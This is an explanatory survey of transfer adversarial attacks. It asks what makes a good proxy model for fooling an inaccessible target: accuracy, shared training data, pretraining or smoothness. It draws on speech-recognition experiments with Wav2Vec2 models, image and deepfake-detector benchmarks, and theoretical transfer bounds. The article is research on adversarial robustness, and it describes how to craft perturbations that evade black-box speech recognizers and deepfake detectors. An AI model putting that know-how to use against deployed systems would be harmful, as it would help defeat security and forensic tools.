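# What makes a good proxy model for transferred adversarial attacks: accuracy, training data or smoothness

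## Proxy models, transfer attacks and how their success is measured

In a transfer attack, an attacker tries to fool a machine-learning model they cannot inspect, called the target. They take a different model that they do have, called the proxy, find a small change to an input that makes the proxy go wrong, and send the changed input to the target. Many papers call the proxy the "surrogate" or "source" and the target the "victim". The changed input often has no effect on the target, but sometimes it works almost every time. Part of this difference comes from the attacker's method, but a lot of it comes from the choice of proxy, and researchers disagree about what makes a good one.

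### Adversarial examples and access to the model

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong, though a person would notice little or no change. The usual example is a photograph with faint noise added, which makes a classifier misidentify an object that people still recognise. In speech recognition, the altered recording sounds nearly the same as the original, but the recognizer writes down different words, and in the worst case the attacker chooses them. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the idea back to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to build such inputs using gradients, and later attacks refined it.

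The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's access to the model. With full access, which NIST calls the white-box setting, the attacker knows the architecture and parameters and can compute anything the developer could. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs, as any customer of a cloud service can. Some black-box attacks send the target many slightly different inputs and observe how its outputs change. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, notes that queries cost money and that too many can alert the defender. It also describes a case with no access at all, in which a person whose phone calls go through a surveillance system may know that software transcribes them but cannot query it.

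A transfer attack remains possible even there, because the attacker builds the input on the proxy. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) defines the setting strictly. The attacker has full access to the proxy but no access to the target's parameters or gradients, and cannot query the target while building the input. NIST also counts methods in which the attacker first queries the target to train a proxy that imitates it.

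### How the attack works

The attacker starts by choosing a proxy, perhaps a public model that does the same job as the target. A neural network learns by reducing its loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the desired one. During training, the gradient of the loss shows the developer how to adjust the parameters. An attacker who holds the parameters can leave them alone and take the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gradient shows, for every pixel or every instant of sound, which direction of change would raise the loss. The attacker moves the input a little in that direction, computes the gradient again, and repeats. Written out, for a proxy f, an input x with true answer y, and a loss L, the aim is to

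find the x′ that maximizes L(f(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. For images, it usually caps the change to any single pixel. Without a budget the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the photograph with a different one. The attacker then gives x′, unchanged, to the target, which is not part of the formula.

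The formula as written describes an untargeted attack, which only has to cause an error. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the output, replaces y with it, and lowers the loss instead of raising it. Abdullah and colleagues illustrate the difference with a recording of the word "lock". An untargeted attack succeeds if the recognizer writes anything else, while a targeted attack with "open" as its goal succeeds only if the recognizer writes "open". Some targets are also harder to reach than others; it may well be easier to turn "lock" into "clock" than into "open".

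### Scoring an attack on speech

An image classifier's errors can be counted because each prediction is either right or wrong, but a speech recognizer's transcript can be partly wrong. The standard measure of transcript error is the word error rate (WER), which is calculated by aligning the transcript with a reference text, counting the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and dividing by the number of words in the reference. WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

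Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, built two success measures from it:

- targeted success = max(1 − WER to the attacker's text, 0)
- untargeted success = min(WER to the true text, 1)

Suppose the speaker says "please lock the door" and the attacker wants the transcript "open every window now". Both texts have four words, with none in common. These are five transcripts the target might produce, with their scores.

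| Target's transcript | WER to attacker's text | Targeted success | WER to true text | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| please lock the door | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| please lock a door | 100% | 0 | 25% | 0.25 |
| open every window no | 25% | 0.75 | 100% | 1 |
| opens ever windows know | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| open every window now and then call my bank | 125% | 0 | 225% | 1 |

The zeros in the last two rows look odd. "Opens ever windows know" is plainly a slightly garbled version of the attacker's sentence, but it scores zero because every word is off by a letter. The longest transcript contains the whole command, but it also scores zero because its five extra words outnumber the four correct ones. The max and min in the formulas keep the scores between 0 and 1 in such cases.

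Olivier and colleagues therefore also score by character. The garbled sentence needs four single-letter corrections to match the attacker's 21-character sentence, counting spaces, so its character error rate is about 19% and its targeted success is 81% instead of 0. But even two unrelated English sentences have a character error rate of only about 80 to 85%, so a character-level success below roughly 20% means very little.

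Speech researchers often express the perturbation budget as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(energy of the recording / energy of the perturbation).

A higher figure means a quieter perturbation. At 30 dB the recording has 1,000 times the energy of the added noise, and at 22 dB it has about 160 times.

### Why success on the proxy guarantees nothing

Adversarial attacks nearly always fool the proxy model they were made on, but they fool other models much less often. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran a large set of published attacks under the same conditions, mostly with the same image classifier as the proxy. One basic attack of the kind described above fooled the proxy on 99.6% of images. The same images fooled a second classifier of a broadly similar type 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer,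 which has a quite different architecture, 7.5% of the time. Deepfake detectors, which sort real pictures of faces from manipulated ones, show the same gap. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors and used each as a proxy against all the others. Their two attacks fooled the proxy more than 99% of the time on average, but the average transfer rates were 7.21% for one attack and 19.52% for the other.

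When an attack fails to transfer, the cause is a kind of overfitting. The attacker follows the proxy's gradient, which partly reflects peculiarities of that one model, such as its random initialization, its architecture and the order of its training data. Many attacks also stop as soon as the proxy errs, which leaves the input only just across the proxy's decision boundary, the line in input space where its answer changes. The target's boundary may be in a slightly different place. Abdullah and colleagues measured the effect using the easiest goal they could think of, the transcript that the speech recognizer already ranked second most likely. Inputs that only just made the proxy output that transcript transferred 6.5% of the time. Inputs that made it do so with high confidence transferred 40% of the time, but had more audible distortion.

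Attacks that fool the proxy more often do not reliably transfer better either. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes a version of the basic attack that takes one step instead of many. It fooled the proxy on only 49.2% of images, half as often as the iterative version, but it fooled the other models more often, with success rates of 54.6% against 36.5% on the similar classifier and 11.9% against 7.5% on the transformer. The iterative version's extra steps had fitted the attack to quirks of the proxy. *Contract And Conquer* (2026), a paper about attacks with provable success, describes the lack of any guarantee as an important disadvantage of transfer attacks, and of known black-box methods generally.

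### Why transfer rates from different studies do not compare

A transfer rate is the share of adversarial inputs built on a proxy that also succeed on the target. Its value depends on several choices that vary from paper to paper.

The most obvious difference between studies is the budget, which limits how much an attack may change the input. When Olivier and colleagues lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 30 dB to 22 dB, allowing about six times as much noise energy, targeted success rose from 66% to 86.4% against one recognizer but fell from 50.7% to 49.4% against another. No fixed factor can therefore convert a success rate at one budget into a rate at another. The image studies also use different budgets. Wang and colleagues let each pixel change by twice as much as Mamede and colleagues do.

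The choice of measure can matter even more. Olivier and colleagues scored the same recordings in two ways and report a targeted success of 29% by character and 0% by word for one pair of recognizers, and 47% and 0% for another. Abdullah and colleagues use an even stricter rule, counting a success only when the target writes exactly the attacker's text, so "open every window no" would count as a failure. Awad and colleagues report the target's accuracy on the adversarial images, so a low number means that the attack transferred well.

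Studies also differ in which inputs they count. Mamede and colleagues exclude images that the target misclassified before the attack. Wang and colleagues calculate the success rate over all adversarial images, so a target's ordinary mistakes can count as successes. One of their targets had gone through adversarial training (training on adversarial inputs so that the model resists them). It misclassified about 40% of images under the weakest attacks and only a few percentage points more under many much more effective ones. Most of that 40% is probably the model's normal error rate.

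Averages can also make detectors look fairly safe when another measure makes them look badly exposed. Mamede and colleagues report averages of 7.21% and 19.52%, but they also report a figure of 64.48%, which counts a picture as a success if any version of it fooled the target, regardless of which attack and proxy produced that version. This figure excludes the proxies most similar to the target. It is an upper bound, because a real attacker would need feedback from the target to know which version to send.

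*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that under a common and permissive test protocol, the choice of proxy alone can produce a high transfer rate, which overstates how well the attack itself generalizes. The most useful comparisons are therefore those within a single study, where one team changes the proxy and keeps everything else the same.

### What a "strong" proxy might be

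A "strong" proxy most naturally means an accurate one, which does its ordinary task well. Olivier and colleagues used the word in this sense when they concluded that "strong ASR models are likely better proxies than weaker ones" (ASR is automatic speech recognition), after seeing recognizers with very little labelled training data do badly as proxies.

A proxy might instead be good because its training data resembles the target's. Two models trained on the same recordings may rely on the same fragile cues, regardless of their accuracy.

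A proxy and its target are even more closely related when both derive from the same pretrained model. Many private models start as a public pretrained model, the base model, which a company then fine-tunes, or trains further on a smaller dataset of its own. An attacker can download the same base model. Whether a successful attack then counts as transfer depends partly on the definition. Olivier and colleagues separate such pairs in their results and do not treat them as transferred attacks, while Mamede and colleagues count every pair of distinct detectors and treat shared pretraining as one of the factors to measure.

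Smoothness may also make a model a good proxy. The input gradient of a smooth model changes little as the input moves, so the direction an attacker finds at one point stays useful further along, and perhaps on other models too.

Lastly, a strong proxy could be one that is itself hard to fool, usually because of adversarial training. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained image models made better proxies than ordinary ones. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended image models by how well they resist direct attack, drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and found no consistent link between resistance and transfer in this small sample of ten. The two results may be compatible despite appearing to conflict, since the first compares defended models with undefended ones and the second compares defended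 models with each other.

These properties tend to occur together. A recognizer with extensive pretraining is usually more accurate and more likely to share data with other recognizers. But some of the properties conflict. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, according to NIST, so the proxy that is hardest to fool will seldom be the most accurate. An attacker who picks the best public model gets some mixture of these properties. It is still unclear which of them raises the transfer rate when the others stay fixed, and whether it is the same one for speech recognizers as for image classifiers.

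## The speech recognition experiments that raised the question

In speech recognition, the idea that a stronger model makes a better proxy comes from two 2022 papers. The first found that targeted attacks could transfer between recognizers of a new type, although they had hardly ever transferred between older ones. The second, by the same two researchers and others, tried such attacks on twelve targets and then varied the quality of the proxy. Its conclusion about strong and weak proxies rests on a few numbers from one easily misread table.

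### Recognizers that learn from untranscribed speech

A conventional speech recognizer learns from recordings paired with transcripts, which are expensive to produce. Wav2Vec2, a newer type that Baevski and colleagues introduced in *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), can do much of its learning from recordings alone, through self-supervised pretraining. The procedure hides stretches of audio that last about 0.3 seconds on average and together cover about half of a 15-second clip. For each hidden stretch, the network has to pick the right sound representations from a set of candidates. Developers then fine-tune the network on transcribed speech so that it learns to produce text.

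The mistakes of lightly fine-tuned models show what each stage contributes. When Baevski and colleagues fine-tuned a large version on only ten minutes of transcribed speech, it mostly got the sounds right but the spelling wrong, writing "coud" for "could" and "wil" for "will". With an hour, it still wrote "fud" for "food". With ten hours, many of its most common errors were in names and small words such as "in" and "and". With 960 hours, its WER fell to about 2%.

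LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings, has a 960-hour training set. Wav2Vec2 comes in two sizes, Base and Large, so "Large LS960" is the Large model trained on those 960 hours.

### Transfer between Wav2Vec2 models

Abdullah and colleagues reported in *SoK* that targeted attacks did not transfer even between two copies of an older recognizer that differed only in their random seed. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, tested whether this held for newer designs. Four of their seven recognizers were conventional, two using an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step, and two using a Transformer. The other three were Wav2Vec2 models: two Base models, fine-tuned on 100 and 960 hours of speech, and one Large model, fine-tuned on 960 hours.

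All seven models transcribed speech accurately, with word error rates between 2.9% and 6.3%. They were also all vulnerable to an attacker with full access. The targeted attack worked on every recording for five of them, and on 66% and 91% of recordings for the two LSTM models.

Olivier and Raj then took seven pairs of models, built attacks on one model in each pair and tested them on the other. In the table, an encoder is the part of a recognizer that turns sound into features. It can produce a transcript by itself or pass its features to a decoder that produces the text.

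| Proxy | Target | Any weights in common? | Targeted attack: WER to attacker's text | Untargeted attack: WER to true text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder | LSTM encoder-decoder | Yes, the encoder | 85.8% | 121% |
| Transformer encoder | LSTM encoder-decoder | No | 95.8% | 14.1% |
| LSTM encoder | Transformer encoder-decoder | No | 108% | 34.3% |
| Wav2Vec2 Base, 960 h | Wav2Vec2 Base, 100 h | Same pretrained model | 48.2% | 80.0% |
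| Wav2Vec2 Base, 100 h | Wav2Vec2 Base, 960 h | Same pretrained model | 61.1% | 84.4% |
| Wav2Vec2 Base, 960 h | Wav2Vec2 Large | No | 91.4% | 45.9% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large | Wav2Vec2 Base, 960 h | No | 62.7% | 37.5% |

The targeted column counts errors against the attacker's chosen sentence, so a lower figure is better for the attacker. Attacks between the conventional models produced almost none of the attacker's words, even for the pair that shared an entire encoder. Three of the four Wav2Vec2 pairs did far better, with roughly four or five of every ten words coming out as the attacker wanted. As far as Olivier and Raj knew, nobody had previously shown a targeted attack that transferred between speech recognizers.

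Three successes out of four is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two of them were between Base models that started from the same pretrained weights, so the proxy was closely related to the target. The only success between models with different sizes and initial weights was from Large to Base, and the attack from Base to Large failed.

The Large model was the more accurate of the two, so that asymmetry could mean that stronger proxies work better, or simply that the Large model is harder to fool, since reversing a pair changes the target as well as the proxy. The table includes a fairer comparison, in which the target stays fixed. Olivier and Raj attacked the Base model fine-tuned on 960 hours using two proxies, the Large model, with a WER of 2.9% on ordinary speech, and the Base model fine-tuned on 100 hours, with a WER of 6.3%. The targeted attacks from the two did about equally well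 (62.7% and 61.1%). The untargeted attack raised the target's WER to 84.4% with the Base proxy, but only to 37.5% with the Large one. The Base proxy shared pretrained weights with the target, which apparently made up for its having about twice the error rate.

Olivier and Raj also built an untargeted attack on the Base model after pretraining but before any fine-tuning, when it could not transcribe anything. Since the model produced no transcript, the attack pushed its internal representation of the altered recording as far as it could from that of the original. With noise at 20 dB, the WER of the two fine-tuned Base models rose to 82.3% and 96.4%. The Large model reached only 10%, and no conventional model went above 24%. So a network with no accuracy as a recognizer can be an excellent proxy for models fine-tuned from it, though this one was a poor proxy for the other models.

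### Twelve targets in three groups

A single success between separately pretrained models is weak evidence, so Olivier and colleagues tested the effect more thoroughly in *Watch What You Pretrain For*. They took 85 utterances and built each perturbation on two proxies at once, which makes it harder for the attack to depend on the quirks of either. They used a third model only to decide when to stop, much like a validation set in ordinary machine learning, because progress on a model that plays no part in computing the perturbation is better evidence of transfer than progress on the proxies. The noise was at about 30 dB.

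The results depended heavily on how the target had learned.

| Targets | Number | Targeted success, by word |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on speech similar to the proxies' | 6 | 50 to 81% |
| Pretrained on other data | 2 | 21.7% and 19.7% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6 to 8% |

These figures are averages of the word-level score, so 81% means that about four in five of the attacker's words came out right, not that 81% of the recordings produced the whole sentence. Unrelated sentences score close to zero, so even the middle group's 20% is a real, though weak, effect. Olivier and colleagues describe both targets in that group as above 20%, although their table gives 19.7% for one of them. With 85 utterances, chance alone could move a score near 20% by about eight points either way, so the difference is too small to matter. The 6 to 8% in the bottom group may partly reflect accidental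 matches on common words such as "the".

Olivier and colleagues also tried louder noise on the bottom group, in case 30 dB was too quiet to affect those models, but it did not help. The perturbations that pushed the proxies towards the attacker's sentence did not do the same to these targets at any volume tried.

Olivier and colleagues concluded that self-supervised pretraining was "the main cause" of the transfer. To test this more directly, they trained Wav2Vec2 models from scratch on transcribed speech only, and those models showed very little transfer. However, they had a WER of 9.1%, while *wav2vec 2.0* reports 3.0% for a Large model trained from scratch on the same 960 hours. Because the models without pretraining were also less accurate, the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of pretraining from that of accuracy. The workshop version published the following year, *Transferable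 Adversarial Perturbations Between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2023), calls pretraining "a major cause" instead, which fits the evidence better.

The middle group is another reason to be careful about crediting pretraining in general. Its two targets also had self-supervised pretraining, but on different data, and the attack did less than half as well on them as on the least vulnerable of the first six. So the proxies must have shared more with the first group than a training method.

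These results are limited to recognizers of their time. The pretrained model families in the experiment, including Wav2Vec2, HuBERT, WavLM and Data2Vec, were state of the art in 2022. Work from 2026 has so far confirmed the vulnerability mainly for untargeted attacks. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) raised the average WER of fine-tuned recognizers from 16.4% to 92.6% using only the public models they were built on. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks still transfer between Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, but not to a small version of Whisper, a recognizer trained on transcribed speech.

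### One pretrained model, different amounts of labelled speech

The experiment with twelve targets showed which targets are exposed, but it used the same proxies throughout and so could not compare them. To find out which proxies are good, Olivier and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with a simpler attack that used one proxy at a time. The proxies were copies of the same pretrained Base model, fine-tuned on 960 hours, 10 hours or 1 hour of transcribed speech. An appendix adds a copy fine-tuned on 100 hours. The target of most interest was Large LS960, which started from different weights than the proxies.

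The table below gives their results against that target, alongside the error rates on ordinary speech that *wav2vec 2.0* reports for Base models fine-tuned on the same amounts of speech. Olivier and Raj may not have used the same copies of these models, but theirs should be close. On their own copies, they measured error rates of 3.5% for the 960-hour model and 6.3% for the 100-hour model.

| Transcribed speech used to fine-tune the proxy | WER on ordinary speech | Targeted success by character | Targeted success by word |
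|---|---|---|---|
| 960 hours | 3.4% | 44.6% | 11% |
| 100 hours | 6.1% | 20.4% | 0% |
| 10 hours | 11.1% | 13.5% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 24.5% | 8.3% | 0% |

Success falls at every step as the proxy gets worse. Olivier and colleagues based their conclusion about strong proxies on this result.

The original table's caption swaps the rows and columns. It labels the rows as proxies and the columns as targets, but the table's header puts the proxies in the columns, and the success rates quoted in the text (25 to 46% and 2 to 3%) match the table only if the header is right. If the caption were right, the figures 44.6%, 13.5% and 8.3% would describe attacks built on Large LS960 and aimed at the Base copies. They would then suggest that recognizers with little fine-tuning are hard to attack, which would be a finding about targets and have no bearing on which proxy to choose.

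The table also contains attacks from one Base copy to another, which Olivier and colleagues do not count as transfer. The copies were identical after pretraining and fine-tuning changed them only somewhat, so an attacker who holds one already has most of what is inside the others. A successful attack shows that fine-tuning left the original weaknesses in place, which is a serious problem for anyone who deploys such a model. But it does not show that separately trained models share weaknesses, which an attacker needs when the target's origin is unknown. The comparison therefore has to use a target such as Large LS960.

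### How to read the low scores

The main scores here are measured by character, which is more lenient than the word-level measure used in the test with twelve targets. Character scores below about 20% mean very little, so Olivier and colleagues count a score above 20% as partial success and a lower score as failure. By that rule, the proxy fine-tuned on 960 hours partly succeeded, the one fine-tuned on 100 hours only just did, and the other two failed.

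The last two rows are therefore little help in judging which proxy is weaker, because a score of 13.5% is not meaningfully better than one of 8.3% if the attacker's text has left no recognizable trace in either case. The results are closer to one proxy that works, one on the borderline and two that do not work than to a steady decline over four. The contrast is greater by word, where the best proxy scores 11% and the others score zero.

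Even the best proxy's result is weak compared with the 50 to 81% in the larger experiment, which also used the stricter measure. The difference is probably due largely to the attack, which in the larger experiment used two proxies and a third model as a check. An attacker might gain more from adding a second proxy than from finding a better single one, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle that.

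Olivier and colleagues found that the attack fooled every weaker proxy more than 99% of the time, so the failure lies entirely in the transfer. Even a recognizer with an hour of fine-tuning, which gets about one word in four wrong on ordinary speech, could be pushed into writing the attacker's sentence almost perfectly. Perhaps part of the perturbation goes into correcting that one model's bad spelling, which would not help against a target that spells well, but this is a guess that the experiment does not test.

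### What else changed along with accuracy

The experiment varied only the proxy's fine-tuning and kept the architecture, pretrained weights, target and attack the same. This makes it a much cleaner test than comparing several unrelated public models. But it covers only one pretrained model, and adding fine-tuning data changes more than a recognizer's accuracy.

Besides accuracy, the most important difference between the proxies is how much their training overlaps with the target's. The target, Large LS960, was trained on the transcripts of all 960 hours of LibriSpeech. The best proxy was trained on the same transcripts, while the proxies trained on 10 hours and one hour used only about 1% and 0.1% as much. If similar training data made a good proxy and accuracy were irrelevant, we would expect the same ranking.

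The amount of training also differed. The recipe in *wav2vec 2.0* uses 13,000 network updates to fine-tune on one hour of speech and 320,000 to fine-tune on 960 hours. A longer run gives the network more opportunity to move away from its pretrained state and settle into a solution suited to the task, perhaps the same one the target reached.

The attack's success rate also does not fall in proportion to the proxy's accuracy. Going from 960 to 100 hours of training data raises the WER by less than three points, and both models are usable recognizers, yet the success rate falls by more than half. With even less data, the WER gets much worse, but the success rate is already so low that it can barely fall further. If accuracy explains these results, small differences among good models must have a large effect. The table can't confirm this because only two proxies are at or above the 20% line.

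The answer also depends on how a recognizer's accuracy is measured. The WERs above are for the network alone. Many recognizers add a separate language model, which chooses the more plausible words when the network is unsure and corrects many spelling mistakes. With a fairly simple language model, Baevski and colleagues reduced the Base model's WER from 11.1% to 4.3% for 10 hours of fine-tuning, and from 24.5% to 5.5% for one hour. A customer would consider those systems decent, but an attacker who takes gradients from the underlying network would still be using one of the two proxies that failed. The error rate advertised for a finished product can therefore be a poor guide to its value as a proxy.

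Testing a proxy as accurate as the best one here, but trained to transcribe on entirely different recordings, would help separate the effects of accuracy and shared data. If its attacks worked as well against Large LS960, accuracy would be the better explanation, but if they worked only as well as those from the 10-hour copy, the shared transcripts would be.

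## What theory says a proxy needs

The more accurate proxies in the speech experiment had also trained for longer and on more of the target's data, so the results could not show which difference mattered. Theory can consider these properties separately. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives a short formula for the harm a transferred attack does to its target, and the formula does not include the proxy's accuracy. A theorem in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) includes accuracy, along with gradient alignment and smoothness, but it guarantees very little for real models.

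### How far the target's loss rises

Demontis and colleagues measure transfer by the target's loss on the altered input. When the loss rises far enough, the target gets the answer wrong.

Write g for the target's input gradient and p for the proxy's, both taken at the original input. If the attacker adds a small perturbation δ, the target's loss rises by about δ · g, the sum of the products of matching entries. The attacker does not know g, so they choose the δ that raises the proxy's loss the most, which is the one with the largest δ · p. Suppose the budget ε limits the total length of the perturbation. The best choice is then to spend the whole budget in the direction of p:

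δ = ε p / ‖p‖

Putting this δ into the expression for the target gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε (p · g) / ‖p‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If it is negative, the attack lowers the target's loss and makes the right answer more secure.

A modest difference in the angle between a proxy's gradient and the target's can decide whether an attack works on a particular input. Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the attacker's budget is 0.1. An attacker with full access would follow that gradient and raise the target's loss by 0.1 × 5 = 0.50. Proxy A has a gradient along (1, 0), so its cosine with the target's gradient is 3/5 = 0.6, and an attack built on it raises the target's loss by 0.30. Proxy B has a gradient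 along (0, 1) and a cosine of 0.8, so its attack raises the loss by 0.40. If the target gets this input wrong once its loss has risen by 0.35, only the attack from B works.

The length of the proxy's gradient has no effect, because the attacker uses only its direction. Proxy A would do equally well with a gradient of (100, 0) or (0.01, 0). The formula doesn't contain either model's error rate. When several proxies are used against the same target with the same budget, ε and ‖g‖ are the same for all of them, and only the cosine differs. To first order, accuracy can help a proxy only by bringing its gradient closer in direction to the target's. This fits a speech result in which Olivier and Raj used a pretrained network that could not transcribe anything to craft attacks that still badly degraded the recognizers fine-tuned from it.

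The calculation requires only a loss and a gradient, so it applies to speech recognizers as well as classifiers, and to targeted as well as untargeted attacks. The cosine changes slightly under a per-pixel budget, where the attacker moves every pixel by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of the proxy's gradient there. The proxy's gradient then has to match the sign of the target's gradient at the pixels to which the target is most sensitive.

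### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues define three quantities that should affect transfer. Two of them come straight from the formula.

The size of the target's input gradient, ‖g‖, measures how exposed the target is and limits what any attack of this kind can achieve with any proxy. A developer can reduce it with regularization, which penalizes a model during training for unnecessary complexity. Its value does not depend on which proxy the attacker chooses.

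Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the proxy's gradient and the target's. It equals the share of a full-access attack's damage that a transferred attack retains, which is 60% for A and 80% for B in the example. Alignment depends on both models, so the same proxy can be well aligned with one target and badly aligned with another.

Real cosines are much lower than those in the example. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 0.141 between two ordinarily trained image classifiers of different architectures, on small colour pictures of 3,072 numbers each. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.018, so 0.141 is far above chance, but an attack built on one classifier would keep only about 14% of its force against the other. Transfer can still succeed because full-access attacks are much stronger than they need to be. If a direct attack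 can fool the target with a tenth of its budget, an attack through a proxy that keeps 14% of its force will fool it too.

The remaining quantity is the variability of the proxy's loss surface. Imagine training the same kind of proxy many times, each time on a fresh sample of similar data, and recording its loss at one fixed input. The variability is the variance of those losses:

V = E[loss²] − (E[loss])²,

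with the averages taken over the different training samples. The attacker searches the proxy's loss surface for a high point, and if that surface changes a lot from one sample to another, the high point they find probably belongs to their own copy. Demontis and colleagues illustrate this with a sketch of a jagged loss curve, on which the attack climbs a small local peak. The same input fails against an identical kind of classifier trained on other data, because the peak has moved. On a smoother curve, the attack finds a broad rise that the other models also have.

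The formula does not account for variability, because a straight-line approximation has no local peaks for an attack to get stuck on. The case for variability is a separate, plausible argument about attacks that take many steps. Variability has a practical advantage over the cosine, because an attacker can estimate it by training several proxies, while the cosine depends on the gradient of a target they cannot inspect. But Demontis and colleagues warn that variability and gradient size cannot be compared between different types of model. Variability could therefore help an attacker choose between two neural networks trained the same way, but not between a neural network and a decision tree, whereas the cosine could be used for both comparisons.

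### Smoothness and the limits of a straight line

The formula approximates the target's loss as a straight line, which is accurate for a small enough step. Over a longer step, the loss curves away from that line, and smoothness describes how much.

*TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls a model β-smooth if moving the input by some distance never changes its gradient by more than β times that distance. A model with β = 0 has a constant gradient, so a straight-line approximation is exact. Zhang and colleagues use a more local measure. They average the loss's curvature in its most sharply curved direction over a set of ordinary inputs. At each input, this curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input. For both measures, a smaller number means a smoother model.

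If the curvature never exceeds σ, upwards or downwards, the straight-line estimate is off by at most σε²/2. For a target with σ = 10, this is 0.05, so the true rise in loss is between 0.35 and 0.45 for proxy B and between 0.25 and 0.35 for proxy A. B is still at least as good. With σ = 100, the possible error is 0.5, which is more than either predicted rise, so A could easily turn out to be the better proxy. Doubling the budget doubles the predicted rise but quadruples the possible error. Alignment at the original input should therefore matter most for very small perturbations, and smoothness should matter more as the budget grows.

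The proxy's own smoothness matters for a related reason. An attack might fool a sharply curved proxy by exploiting a sudden bend in its loss that the target does not share. If the proxy has no sudden bends, an attack can only succeed by moving the input a good distance along the proxy's gradient, which is more likely to affect the target too.

### A guaranteed minimum for the transfer rate

Yang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a lower bound, a value that the transfer rate cannot fall below. Zhang and colleagues adapted it by replacing β with their local measure of smoothness. For an untargeted attack, the bound is

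P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (eₚ + eₜ) − [ε(1 + α) − cₚ(1 − α)] / (ε − cₜ) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − cₜ)] · √(2 − 2s).

Here α is the chance that the attack fails to fool the proxy, eₚ and eₜ are the error rates of the proxy and the target on ordinary inputs, and s is the lowest cosine between their gradients on any ordinary input. The other two symbols are distances:

- cₚ = the minimum of (w − l − σₚε²/2) / ‖p‖
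- cₜ = the maximum of (w − l + σₜε²/2) / ‖g‖

In each, l is the model's loss on the right answer before the attack, w is its lowest loss on any wrong answer after the attack, and σ is its highest curvature. An attack that fools the proxy must move the input at least cₚ along the proxy's gradient, and any attack that moves it more than cₜ along the target's gradient fools the target.

The proof connects these two distances. Suppose the attack fooled the proxy, which means it moved the input at least cₚ along the proxy's gradient. If the target's gradient pointed the same way, the attack would have moved the input equally far along both. Because the gradients differ by some angle, the distance along the target's gradient may be shorter, by at most ε√(2 − 2s). If that distance still exceeds cₜ, the target misclassifies the input too. The rest of the proof accounts for inputs on which the attack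 failed against the proxy, and subtracts inputs that either model misclassified before the attack.

An attacker can influence some of these terms and not others.

**The chance of fooling the proxy**, 1 − α, depends on the attack method and is usually close to 1, so there is little room to improve it.

**The error rates** of the two models lower the bound point for point. The attacker can choose a proxy with a low error rate but has no control over the target's. Zhang and colleagues consider the case for an accurate proxy obvious. However, the term is in the bound because they count a transfer only if both models classified the original input correctly, which excludes every input the proxy gets wrong. It does not reflect any tendency of inaccurate proxies to point the attack in a worse direction.

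**Gradient similarity** is the only term that involves both models, and the attacker cannot measure it without the target's gradient. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing proxies with one another instead. They argue that if a training method produces models that align well with many others, those models will probably align well with an unknown target too, because angles obey the triangle inequality. If a proxy is 20 degrees from another model, and that model is 30 degrees from the target, the proxy is at most 50 degrees from the target. However, a cosine of 0.141 corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees, and two such angles give a limit of 164 degrees, close to the maximum possible angle of 180. At realistic angles, the suggestion is therefore a rule of thumb that needs testing.

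**Smoothness** in the proxy raises the bound because cₚ increases as the proxy's curvature falls. The attacker can measure this curvature without knowing anything about the target, and can train a smoother proxy if the available one is too sharp. The target's curvature affects cₜ similarly, but the attacker cannot change it.

The bound's curvature terms account for how far the loss departs from a straight line, whereas the formula of Demontis and colleagues treats the loss as straight. The bound applies to classifiers and does not directly cover speech recognizers. It also requires the budget to exceed cₜ and the curvature to stay below its stated maximum all the way from the original input to the altered one. Zhang and colleagues measure curvature only at ordinary inputs.

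### Why the bound does not rank proxies

Suppose every term except similarity is as favourable as it can reasonably be. This means the attack always fools the proxy and moves the input straight along the proxy's gradient, neither model makes ordinary mistakes, and cₜ, which both papers describe as small, is zero. The bound then simplifies to 1 − √(2 − 2s).

| Lowest cosine between the gradients | Guaranteed transfer rate |
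|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 55% |
| 0.8 (as for proxy B) | 37% |
| 0.6 (as for proxy A) | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.141 | none (the formula gives −31%) |

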